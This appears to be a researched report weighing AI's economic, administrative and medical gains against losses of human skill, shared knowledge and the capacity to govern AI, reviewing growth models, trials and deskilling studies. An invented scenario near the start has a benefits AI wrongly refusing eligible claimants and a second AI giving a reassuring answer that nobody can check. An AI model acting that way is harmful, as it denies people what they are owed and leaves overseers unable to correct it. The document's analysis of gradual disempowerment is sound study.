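# Can AI's economic gains offset the collapse of shared knowledge and the loss of human capacity to govern AI?

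## What would it mean for AI's gains to offset its damage?

Artificial intelligence (AI) may make a country richer, its administration cheaper and its medicine better. It may also weaken people's shared knowledge and their ability to govern the AI systems they rely on. Subtracting the damage from the gains makes sense only if wealth and health can make up for lost knowledge and lost control, and writers on AI disagree about whether they can.

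A hypothetical country illustrates the difficulty. Over twenty years, its hospitals, tax office, benefits agency and power grid hand most decisions to AI systems. Output grows by 4 per cent a year, more than doubling over the period. Doctors find cancers earlier and people live longer. At the start, 2,000 officials, statisticians and clinicians could work out why the benefits system refused a claim, or why the hospital software ranked one patient above another, and could change the rule if it was wrong. By the end, about 240 can. Then the benefits system starts refusing a group of claimants who should qualify. The ministry asks a second AI system about the refusals and gets a reassuring answer, but nobody on its staff can tell whether the answer is right.

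Parts of this picture come from two papers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy that thrives by the usual measures while people lose their say in where it goes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) raises the possibility that people could depend completely on expert AI systems in fields they can no longer follow. Neither paper presents its scenario as a description of any country today.

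### Why output can rise while knowledge runs down

Austria's central bank, the OeNB, defines GDP in *Gross domestic product (GDP)* as the monetary value of all goods and services an economy produces in a specified period, adjusted for the intermediate goods used to produce them. Productivity compares output with the inputs used to produce it. The most often quoted measure is labour productivity, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes as output per hour worked.

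GDP is a flow, an amount per year, while the number of people who can check a benefits system is a stock, an amount at a given moment. Next year's stock equals this year's, minus the people who leave, plus the people who learn to do the work. If one in ten of the invented country's 2,000 experts leaves each year and nobody replaces them, about 240 remain after twenty years, and GDP does not record the change. The decline can even raise GDP for a while. When a firm moves its senior staff from teaching juniors to producing, measured output rises at once, but nobody notices the missing skill until it is needed.

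When a country fells a forest and sells the timber, GDP counts the sale but does not subtract the lost trees. GDP "does not deduct the depreciation of assets", the economist Partha Dasgupta told Nautilus in *Nobody Knows the Real Price of a Forest*, which makes it a poor guide to what the future may hold. Net domestic product subtracts wear on machines and buildings, but not the knowledge lost when the people who understand them retire. In *Counting What Counts* (2026), the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP wants governments to track human, social and institutional capital as stocks, alongside produced and natural capital. It also wrote that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone "would be myopic". The group was referring to mass unemployment and new weapons, but the same reasoning applies to lost knowledge. It does not dismiss GDP, since growth has paid for health systems and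 schools.

Two such stocks matter most here. One is a society's ability to produce, check and share reliable knowledge. *Epistemic collapse* is a lasting loss of that ability, though a decline may well stop short of collapse. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways AI could cause the decline: by persuading and manipulating people, by encouraging them to rely on it to think for them, and by narrowing the range of ideas as people and AI systems learn from each other's output.

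The other stock is *governing capacity*: people's ability, through institutions, to understand, check, correct, override and withdraw from the AI systems they depend on. It does not require every citizen to understand the power grid, which hardly any citizen ever did. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, give a useful account of what it does require. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they list four conditions:

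- People can set goals and change them later.
- They have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which engineers call requisite variety.
- The parts of the organisation pull in compatible directions.

The benefits ministry fails on sensing because it cannot detect a wrongful refusal. It may still control its budget, and Chin and colleagues stress that one should always ask who is in control and at what level. The invented country also illustrates their point that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

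### Three senses of "offset"

The claim that AI's gains offset its damage may mean that total welfare, counting how well everyone's life goes now and later, is higher with AI than without it. If the gains arrive early and the damage arrives late, the result depends heavily on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which future effects lose weight in the total. At 3 per cent, a harm fifty years away keeps less than a quarter of its weight; at 1 per cent, it keeps about three-fifths. The total must also include whatever self-government is worth to people, because otherwise the comparison omits part of the damage.

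A different claim is that the winners could compensate the losers. This is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who proposed versions of it in 1939. Suppose AI adoption is worth $100 billion to the people who gain from it, and those who lose would need $60 billion to feel no worse off. AI adoption passes the test because the winners could pay the losers $60 billion and keep $40 billion, even if they never actually pay. Governments routinely use this reasoning in cost-benefit analysis, often hoping that gains and losses will even out over many decisions.

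That hope is weaker in the case of AI for two reasons. First, the test requires putting a price on the loss, and people who no longer understand the systems around them are badly placed to say what they have lost. Second, somebody must have the power to insist that compensation is actually paid. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, doubts that elites who no longer need workers would support a universal basic income. If they are right, the damage would leave people unable to collect compensation, even if AI's gains still passed the Kaldor-Hicks test.

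In the most demanding sense, AI's gains offset its damage only if something else now does what the lost thing did. A town with polluted water can spend a rise in income on a treatment plant, but the income alone doesn't clean the water. Likewise, higher GDP doesn't by itself catch wrongful refusals of benefits. An independent body with its own tools and trained staff might, so it matters whether the country funded one. The invented country could come out ahead on total welfare and pass the Kaldor-Hicks test without replacing anything it lost.

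### The argument that no offset is possible

Writers who deny that the gains can make up for the damage rely on different reasons, and each reason can stand if the others fail. The dependence argument holds that the gains rest on the very thing that is disappearing:

1. AI's gains need people who can check the systems, repair them and supply knowledge that the systems lack.
2. Reliance on AI runs this ability down faster than training and institutions renew it.
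3. AI systems do not take over the checking and the supply of knowledge in time.
4. The losses that follow are larger than the gains that came before.

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, defends much of this for firms. When AI produces plausible output, managers conclude that it has replaced the skill needed to produce it, and they hire fewer juniors. The harm builds up unnoticed as experienced people leave and take their knowledge with them. Using a 2026 model, the economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar reach a related result for society's stock of general knowledge, meaning knowledge useful to a whole community, such as how a disease works. Carvalho applies the argument to institutions, warning that if AI breaks the democratic and economic order, the predicted growth may never come and GDP could shrink. *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact*, an essay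 in The Intrinsic Perspective, makes the broader claim that people enjoy economic growth only because no smarter species competes with them.

Evidence on premise 2 includes trials that measure how people perform once the AI is gone, such as those in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), and figures on junior hiring and training. Premise 3 is the most vulnerable to technical progress. If AI advice keeps improving in fields where human contributions have dwindled for years, that part of the argument loses its support. Premise 4 is easy to overlook, but a long boom followed by a mild decline can still leave the total higher than it would otherwise have been.

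The irreversibility argument does not need the gains to fade by themselves:

1. Past some point, people who have lost governing capacity cannot win it back.
2. From then on they cannot correct errors in the systems that produce and distribute the gains.
3. Given enough time, errors that people cannot correct cost more than the gains are worth.

Kulveit and colleagues hold a strong form of the first premise. They expect *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state, and they think it could become "effectively irreversible". Signs that recovery is still possible would include agencies returning quickly to human judgement after switching off a failing system, and governments still winning disputes with their AI suppliers. Premise 3 also assumes that AI systems will not reliably correct one another in people's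 interest.

This argument and the dependence argument are partly in tension. Rohde's firms get into trouble because AI still requires skilled people, whereas people in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario lose influence because AI no longer requires them. Both may be true in different industries or decades, but AI progress that weakens the first worry tends to strengthen the second.

The non-substitution argument is ethical at its core:

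1. Governing themselves and understanding their world are part of what makes people's lives go well, apart from anything else these bring.
2. Below some minimum of either, no amount of wealth or health makes up the shortfall.
3. Reliance on AI would take people below that minimum.

Post-growth economists, who put well-being before GDP growth, come close to this position. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) accepts AI as a tool for specific problems but objects to autonomous systems that make decisions on people's behalf, because such systems diminish human autonomy. The UN group makes a similar point about nature, warning of a "sustainability mirage" in which growing stocks of other capital hide ecological loss, but it does not extend the warning to self-government.

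No experiment can settle premises 1 and 2, but people's behaviour is evidence against a very strict reading of them. Millions of Indians have left a democracy for better-paid work in the Gulf monarchies, where they have no vote. Most of them can go home, however, while the loss considered here would also remove any way out. Premise 3 is a factual claim about how far reliance on AI will go, so someone who accepts the ethical premises can still reject it.

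### The opposing views

The boldest answer is that the gains are big enough to offset the damage. Carvalho does not share this view but describes the hope for a superabundant world in which AI cures cancer, finds clean energy and frees people from drudgery. Carvalho also cites a 2019 growth model by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones in which automating the production of ideas makes income per person infinite in finite time. That is a mathematical limit rather than a forecast, but a far weaker result would still mean enormous growth. Delaying AI can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient waiting for a drug that AI would have found sooner, so irreversibility alone does not favour caution.

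The reply needs evidence on how large the gains are and how many of them require the harmful kind of adoption. If the invented country could have had nearly all its growth and longer lives while still training its 2,000 experts, then the gains did not require the loss, and the country had no reason to accept it.

A calmer view is that the damage is small or avoidable. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, recall that Socrates warned in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would bring forgetfulness, and that printing, the telephone and the internet met similar fears. They expect licensing, liability and professional pride to keep doctors, lawyers and engineers working to understand problems themselves, even when a machine answers well. *AI as Part of Self* (2026) likewise describes a history in which tools often reorganised mental work without causing decline.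 Neither work treats this history as decisive, because earlier tools mostly stored and transmitted thought, while AI now does some of the reasoning. A fair test would compare licensed professions with fields where nobody checks whether people keep up their skills. If skills decline equally in both, professional norms offer less protection than Kallel and El Louadi hope.

The remaining view is that AI adds more knowledge than it removes. Kallel and El Louadi point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions biologists everywhere can use, and argue that AI can also reduce the work of turning private solutions into public documentation. *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) presents a mathematical model of archives such as Wikipedia, in which an archive can grow healthily or lose quality, depending on the parameters. Yang and colleagues call AI a potential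 "unprecedented lever for improving epistemics" but do not expect the improvement to happen by default.

This may be the strongest of the replies about knowledge. It is weaker on governing capacity, because a result can enter the public record without anyone being able to check it. In the invented country, medical knowledge grew every year, but the ministry still could not tell whether its benefits system was wrong. To answer this, the optimists would have to show that people who work with AI get better at catching its mistakes.

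## How large are the gains in output, public administration and medicine?

So far AI has brought large gains in particular tasks, but no country has recorded a comparable jump in output. Programmers write far more code than before, and Swedish radiologists screening for breast cancer have much less scan reading to do. Forecasts for 2030 range from a barely noticeable gain to growth of about 15 per cent a year. Economists disagree mainly about how much work AI will do by then and how much the remaining work will limit output.

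### Three scenarios for 2030

The widest range of gains comes from a single model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute. The paper simulates a US economy in which AI does a growing share of office, professional and managerial work, under three sets of assumptions. It assigns no probabilities to them.

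| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour's tasks within AI's reach | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Economy-wide productivity, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

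Most of the table follows from one multiplication. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 per cent, of labour's tasks. A 57 per cent gain on those tasks is 0.45 in logarithms, and labour earns about 60 per cent of US income, so economy-wide productivity should rise by roughly 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.60, or 3.2 per cent. The full model gives 3.1 per cent. GDP rises by more than that because higher returns attract investment, which leaves the economy with 13.8 per cent more capital and accounts for over half of the extra output. If capital is harder to add than Korinek and colleagues assume, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario falls from 32 to 21 per cent.

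Hardly any of the growth comes from AI speeding up research, which many enthusiasts expect to matter most. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound, because they assume that physical work still limits research and leave out some of the ways research and automation could reinforce each other. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, financial crises and catastrophic risks. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so we can't use today's figures to rule any of them out.

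In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect, about 4.6 per cent, by an average cost saving of about 14 per cent, and got a productivity gain of 0.66 per cent over ten years. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula that year and got a very different answer. Acemoglu's inputs described the AI of 2023, so the 0.66 per cent figure is out of date, though the GDP gain in the modest scenario is only slightly above his GDP forecast.

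Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, regard growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year as a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years, although they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They suggest first asking how much richer a country will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time takes growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 per cent, a rate that would make the country a hundred times as rich in thirty years.

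Moll and Imas accept that double-digit growth is possible in theory. Ordinarily, each extra machine adds less output than the one before because there are only so many people to work with it. If machines can also do the people's work, that limit disappears and output can grow as fast as the country can build machines. But they argue that this can happen soon only if several conditions hold at once. Automation must spread quickly through the whole economy, and people must keep spending on what machines make rather than on land, personal services or anything else that still needs scarce inputs. Firms must find buyers and invest, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value, and AI must automate research.

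Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US GDP per person will grow by 15 per cent within a single year by the end of 2033. Moll, who put up $40,000, and one partner staked a total of $240,000 that it will not, against $60,000 from three opponents. These odds make sense to the opponents only if they put the chance of such a year above 20 per cent. The bet doesn't settle whether 5 per cent annual growth is a better guess than 12 per cent, since Moll would win either way.

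### Why unautomated work holds output back

The weak-links model is the most developed reason for expecting slower growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), an essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, starts from the idea that production is a chain of tasks limited by its weakest link. A hospital that reads scans instantly still needs someone to perform surgery. After finishing the essay, Jones joined Anthropic as a paid employee on 30 June 2026 and worked on the company's scenarios.

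History gives the model some support. US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that included the arrival of electrification, antibiotics and the internet. A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, as Jones remarks in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026).

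How tightly the weak links bind depends on a number that economists call the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the economy's inputs unlimited, while the other inputs stay as they are. When σ is below 1, output is multiplied by

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 per cent of the US economy. The gain from making it free and unlimited depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs. Output would rise by about 0.5 per cent with σ at 0.2, and by about 2 per cent with σ at 0.5. If AI replaced all cognitive labour, which Jones treats as half of all inputs, output would rise by 19 per cent with σ at 0.2, as Jones reports. It would double with σ at 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use. Published estimates of σ range from below 0.5 to above 1, so the projected doubling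 is uncertain.

The formula also keeps the rest of the economy's inputs fixed, although displaced office workers would presumably look for work there. If all the inputs AI freed up moved there and were equally useful, output would rise to about 2.4 times its old level, even with σ at 0.2. That shift won't happen quickly. In the 2010 to 2019 US data that Korinek and colleagues use, only 19 per cent of unemployed cognitive workers who found a job found it outside cognitive work. Among managers and professionals, the share was 10 per cent.

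Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, turn the idea into a full growth model and fit it to US history. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at individual tasks, so automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Automation also produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. Growth can therefore explode in their model, but the explosion develops slowly. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their results as output 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Jones thinks growth could pass 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links.

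Critics object mostly to the timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) notes that even Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, in which every machine improves at the pace of computer chips, reaches only 13 per cent growth by 2040. It predicts at least 30 per cent because it expects automation to come sooner. In a model described in Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux*, growth may exceed 20 per cent a year once AI has automated 30 per cent of tasks. Korinek and colleagues get 15.4 per cent when AI affects the same share, so those two models disagree less about the effects of automation than the public argument suggests.

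The critics have a point about the history. Earlier machines took over physical work and narrow calculations, and people moved to the tasks that were left. If AI can learn those tasks too, 150 years of steady growth are a less reliable guide to the next twenty. The critics' case is weaker where growth is limited by something other than intelligence, such as the land, permit and months of digging that a power line requires.

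Investors are spending as if the forecasts of faster growth had a fair chance of being right. In *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) model the productivity boom that would justify the AI industry's capital spending. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, they estimate that spending at $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027, and their model implies that average growth would rise from 2 to 7 per cent. The spending is evidence of what the firms believe, but they could be wrong. Railway companies in the 1840s and telecoms companies in the 1990s also expected a boom, and built far more than they could sell.

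Weak links delay AI's benefits, because most of the chain must improve before output rises much. But Jones points out that they may also speed up the harm, because breaking one link can be enough. For example, an attacker could use AI to bring down the payments system before construction is automated. On this view, a country could suffer serious damage years before most of the growth arrives.

### What the output figures show so far

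The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to a revised government estimate reported by Axios in November. That looks close to the substantial scenario, but quarterly growth is erratic, and part of this growth came from building AI infrastructure. Building a data centre raises GDP even if the centre never does anything useful. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution for this reason, while understating how much AI raises productivity elsewhere.

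Output per hour, the better test, was 2.1 per cent higher than a year before, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is at the low end of its range over the previous two years. If AI is already raising productivity across the economy, the effect is too small to separate from ordinary variation. But this is weak evidence against the larger forecasts. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the effects of earlier technologies appeared in economic data only years or decades later, once firms had reorganised around them.

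In software development, a large gain in coding can produce a much smaller gain in output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Somebody must also decide what to build, test the software and persuade people to use it. A 30 per cent rise in releases is still large by the standards of most technologies, but a forecast based on coding activity would overstate it about sixfold.

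It also matters whether a gain keeps growing. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises output per hour once. After everyone has one, productivity stays higher but returns to its old growth rate. The paper contrasts the light bulb with technologies that keep prompting further inventions or that improve research itself. If AI turned out to be like the light bulb, a one-off gain would have to make up for any loss of knowledge that continued year after year.

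### Time saved in government offices

The best-known results from very large trials of AI assistants in public administration rely on staff estimates of the time they saved. In late 2024, the UK government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. Users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, according to the Government Digital Service's 2025 report. That is about 6 per cent of a working day, which would be worth a lot across a whole civil service if the estimate were right and staff put the time to use.

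The UK's Department for Business and Trade examined its own trial more closely. The trial covered 1,000 Copilot licences over three months, and evaluators watched some staff at work and compared them with colleagues who had no access. Copilot users summarised reports faster and better. They made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. Most users liked the assistant, but the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had made the department more productive.

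A randomised experiment in private firms suggests why. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon et al., 2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 firms, some of whom received an AI assistant. Those who used it spent two hours less on email each week, based on software records rather than self-reports. The researchers detected no change in the amount or kind of work people did. An official who finishes a memo early may still have to wait for a lawyer, a minister or a committee.

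Measured output has risen in jobs where the work is easy to count. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. It found that agents resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. A benefits helpline does similar work, so a government might hope for a comparable gain there, but it would also need to check whether callers received the right answer.

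All of these studies used assistants from 2024 or earlier, which were much weaker than today's. Current systems can carry out a whole task rather than draft a paragraph of it, so the old results may well understate what they could do for a tax office. No trial has yet tested the larger promises. In January 2025 the UK government estimated that fully digitising public services could yield £45 billion a year, but that includes ordinary digitisation as well as AI. Most of the money would come from replacing officials' decisions rather than helping with their paperwork. Automated administration has failed worst when it replaced those decisions, and a ministry that does this, like the one in the invented country, loses the people who can check the system.

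### Medicine

Medicine has the best evidence, because doctors are used to running randomised trials. The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read each set of images. In the AI group, a system scored the images for risk and marked suspicious areas, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones.

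The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are found between screenings, often because the earlier screening missed them. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial showed that AI-supported reading was no worse, which was its aim. Screening caught 81 per cent of cancers in the AI group and 74 per cent in the standard group, with the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group.

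MASAI did not measure whether fewer women died. Earlier detection probably saves some lives, but some of the additional cancers would never have caused harm, and treating those does more harm than good. The trial showed that a health service short of radiologists can screen as safely with far less of their time. Radiologists remained in charge of every decision, so this gain did not depend on handing judgement to a machine.

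Evidence on deaths, the outcome patients care about most, is rarer. In a trial at two hospitals in Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) used an AI system to analyse the electrocardiograms of 15,965 patients. For a randomly chosen half, the system warned the doctor when it classified a patient as being at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 per cent of patients in that half had died, against 4.3 per cent of the others, or about one death fewer for every 140 patients. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant, and other hospitals should repeat the trial before anyone relies on the number.

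Other trials measure only an intermediate outcome. Hassan and colleagues (2023) pooled 21 randomised trials, with 18,232 patients, of AI that highlights growths during a colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44 per cent of patients with AI and 36 per cent without. AI did not help them find more of the advanced adenomas that are most likely to become dangerous. A panel writing in the *BMJ* in 2025 weakly recommended against routine use, partly because the likely effect on cancer deaths was small.

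Studies of language models in clinics show a similar gap. Korom and colleagues (2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Kenya, where some clinicians had an AI system that warned them of possible mistakes. Reviewers found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors with AI. But patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better.

The cures that AI companies promise are further off. One of the most advanced drugs that AI helped to design is rentosertib, for a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a 2025 trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained 98 millilitres of lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and mainly tested safety. AI may find promising molecules much faster than chemists did, but human trials will still limit how quickly new drugs arrive,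 because researchers must give a drug to people and wait to see what happens.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP misses some of AI's benefits, just as it misses the loss of knowledge. It includes almost nothing when someone uses a free chatbot to understand a tenancy agreement. Korinek and colleagues leave such household use out of their scenarios for this reason. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated its value by asking Americans how much money they would want for giving up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which over twelve months and about 82 million users came to $97 billion for 2024, or about 0.3 per cent of US GDP. This estimate is rough because people find such questions hard to answer, and it is probably too low for the present because they use AI much more now.

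Longer lives could be worth far more. US regulators typically value a reduction in the risk of death at around $10 million per life saved. At that value, cutting each person's yearly risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 per person per year, more than a tenth of US income per head. GDP would not record this benefit, and might fall if a cheap cure replaced years of expensive treatment. Conversable Economist suggests that better health could matter more for well-being than AI's entire effect on growth, and raises the possibility of several more decades of healthy life. Nobody has evidence that AI will add decades, but even a few more years would change how much risk from AI it is reasonable to accept.

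In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle thinks most of this debate starts with the wrong question, because economists ask how far AI will raise productivity but seldom ask what the higher productivity is for. Growth comes from meeting unmet needs, so a problem stops driving growth once it is solved. People had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the mid-nineteenth century, but under half a second by the late twentieth. Electricity generation now makes up only about 2 per cent of UK GDP, although everything else depends on it. Coyle expects AI's share of GDP to shrink similarly as AI becomes cheap, and trust and human relationships to become more valuable.

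Coyle's argument is partly the weak-links model from the buyer's point of view, and neither can be used to predict when growth will slow. In Coyle's argument, though, the size of the gains depends on what people want. A country that wanted earlier cancer diagnoses has already gained something from AI, and much more than a country that wanted a benefits office whose decisions its citizens can question, even if both report the same GDP.

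The table separates results that researchers have measured from forecasts and from hopes that no trial or model yet supports.

| | Measured | Forecast | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Coding activity up by as much as 180%, software releases by 30% (Demirer, Musolff and Yang); no clear effect on US output per hour | GDP growth of 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% by 2030 (Korinek and colleagues); 4–5% as a baseline (Moll and Imas) | Growth of 30% a year or more |
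| Public administration | Faster summaries but worse slides and data analysis, with no evidence of higher productivity (UK Department for Business and Trade); 26 minutes a day saved, by users' own estimate | £45 billion a year from full digitisation, including AI (UK government) | Agencies that run well with hardly any officials |
| Medicine | 44% fewer mammogram readings with no loss of safety (MASAI); 3.6% against 4.3% of patients dead within 90 days (Lin and colleagues) | Fewer deaths from breast cancer through earlier detection | Cures for most major diseases; decades of extra healthy life |
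| Benefits outside GDP | $97 billion for US users in 2024, from survey answers (Collis and Brynjolfsson) | Growing value as more people use AI at home | Freedom from most unwanted work |

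## Is reliance on AI weakening human skill and shared knowledge?

Experiments on programming, mathematics and reading broadly show that people usually learn less from a task when they let AI do it for them. There is much less evidence that experienced people lose skills they already have. The effect on shared knowledge is harder to judge. Programmers ask far fewer questions in public, and scientists are struggling to check so many new papers, but in the autumn of 2026 AI also settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

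### Do experienced people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Poland. Doctors at four clinics began using AI to highlight growths during colonoscopies in late 2021, but still did some examinations without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the clinics adopted AI with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the unaided examinations before and 22.4 per cent after.

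A six-point fall is large compared with the benefit of AI, which raised detection by eight percentage points in the trials that Hassan and colleagues pooled. If doctors gained eight points with AI and lost six without it, a clinic that used AI for half its patients would gain only about one point overall.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, gives several reasons for caution. The patients in the two periods differed, and Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they do most of the examination. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas as before. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning,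 found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study.

A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped using it. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 per cent, though chance or the extra practice could explain the rise.

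Both results could be right. The Polish doctors worked with and without AI during the same months, and may have come to expect its help. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect fades once the AI is gone. But the Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a loss of skill, as its margin of error includes a fall of roughly five points among the experienced doctors. When a hospital's AI suddenly fails, its doctors are in a similar position to the Polish doctors, because they were relying on the system that same day. Neither study followed doctors who had used AI for many years.

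*Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) quotes Sam Gilbert, a cognition researcher at University College London, who accepts that technology changes what people have an incentive to do but doubts that it changes their basic abilities. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, yet people can still memorise them. This is reassuring about abilities that someone can recover in an afternoon, but less so about colonoscopy, which takes hundreds of examinations to learn, because a hospital needs doctors who have already learned it.

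### People learn less when AI does the work

The evidence is stronger for skills that people have yet to acquire. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required a Python library none of them had used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower (about 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper says 17 per cent). They also weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The research came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had no obvious reason to want this result.

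Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent and took just two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learnt more in any case.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* found a similar loss outside programming. In three randomised experiments, 1,222 people worked on fraction problems or reading questions online, some with an AI assistant that already had the answers to the fraction problems. The assistant then became unavailable without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

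| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people with AI could reach three by asking it for the answers, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone beforehand, and the gap was 6 points instead of 17. The claim that AI makes people give up is weaker, because chance could explain the difference in skipping in the second experiment, which was the largest. People had also used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, and nobody tested them again the next day.

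In the second experiment, as in the programming trial, people who mostly asked for answers did worst, solving 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent solved by people who never had AI. Those who had the assistant but ignored it solved 89 per cent. Ignoring it can't have taught them fractions, so at least part of their lead over the group without AI must come from the kind of people who chose to ignore it.

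Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, partly avoided this problem by charging for help. They randomly assigned 124 people to solve logic puzzles with cheap AI hints, expensive hints or none, then took the hints away. All three groups got faster, by 1.95 correct placements a minute without hints, 1.66 with expensive hints and 1.32 with cheap hints. This order is consistent with easy help reducing learning, but the differences are barely distinguishable from chance, and all three groups were equally accurate at the end. The share of their time that people spent thinking before asking for a hint predicted their improvement better than the number of hints they took, which predicted little of it.

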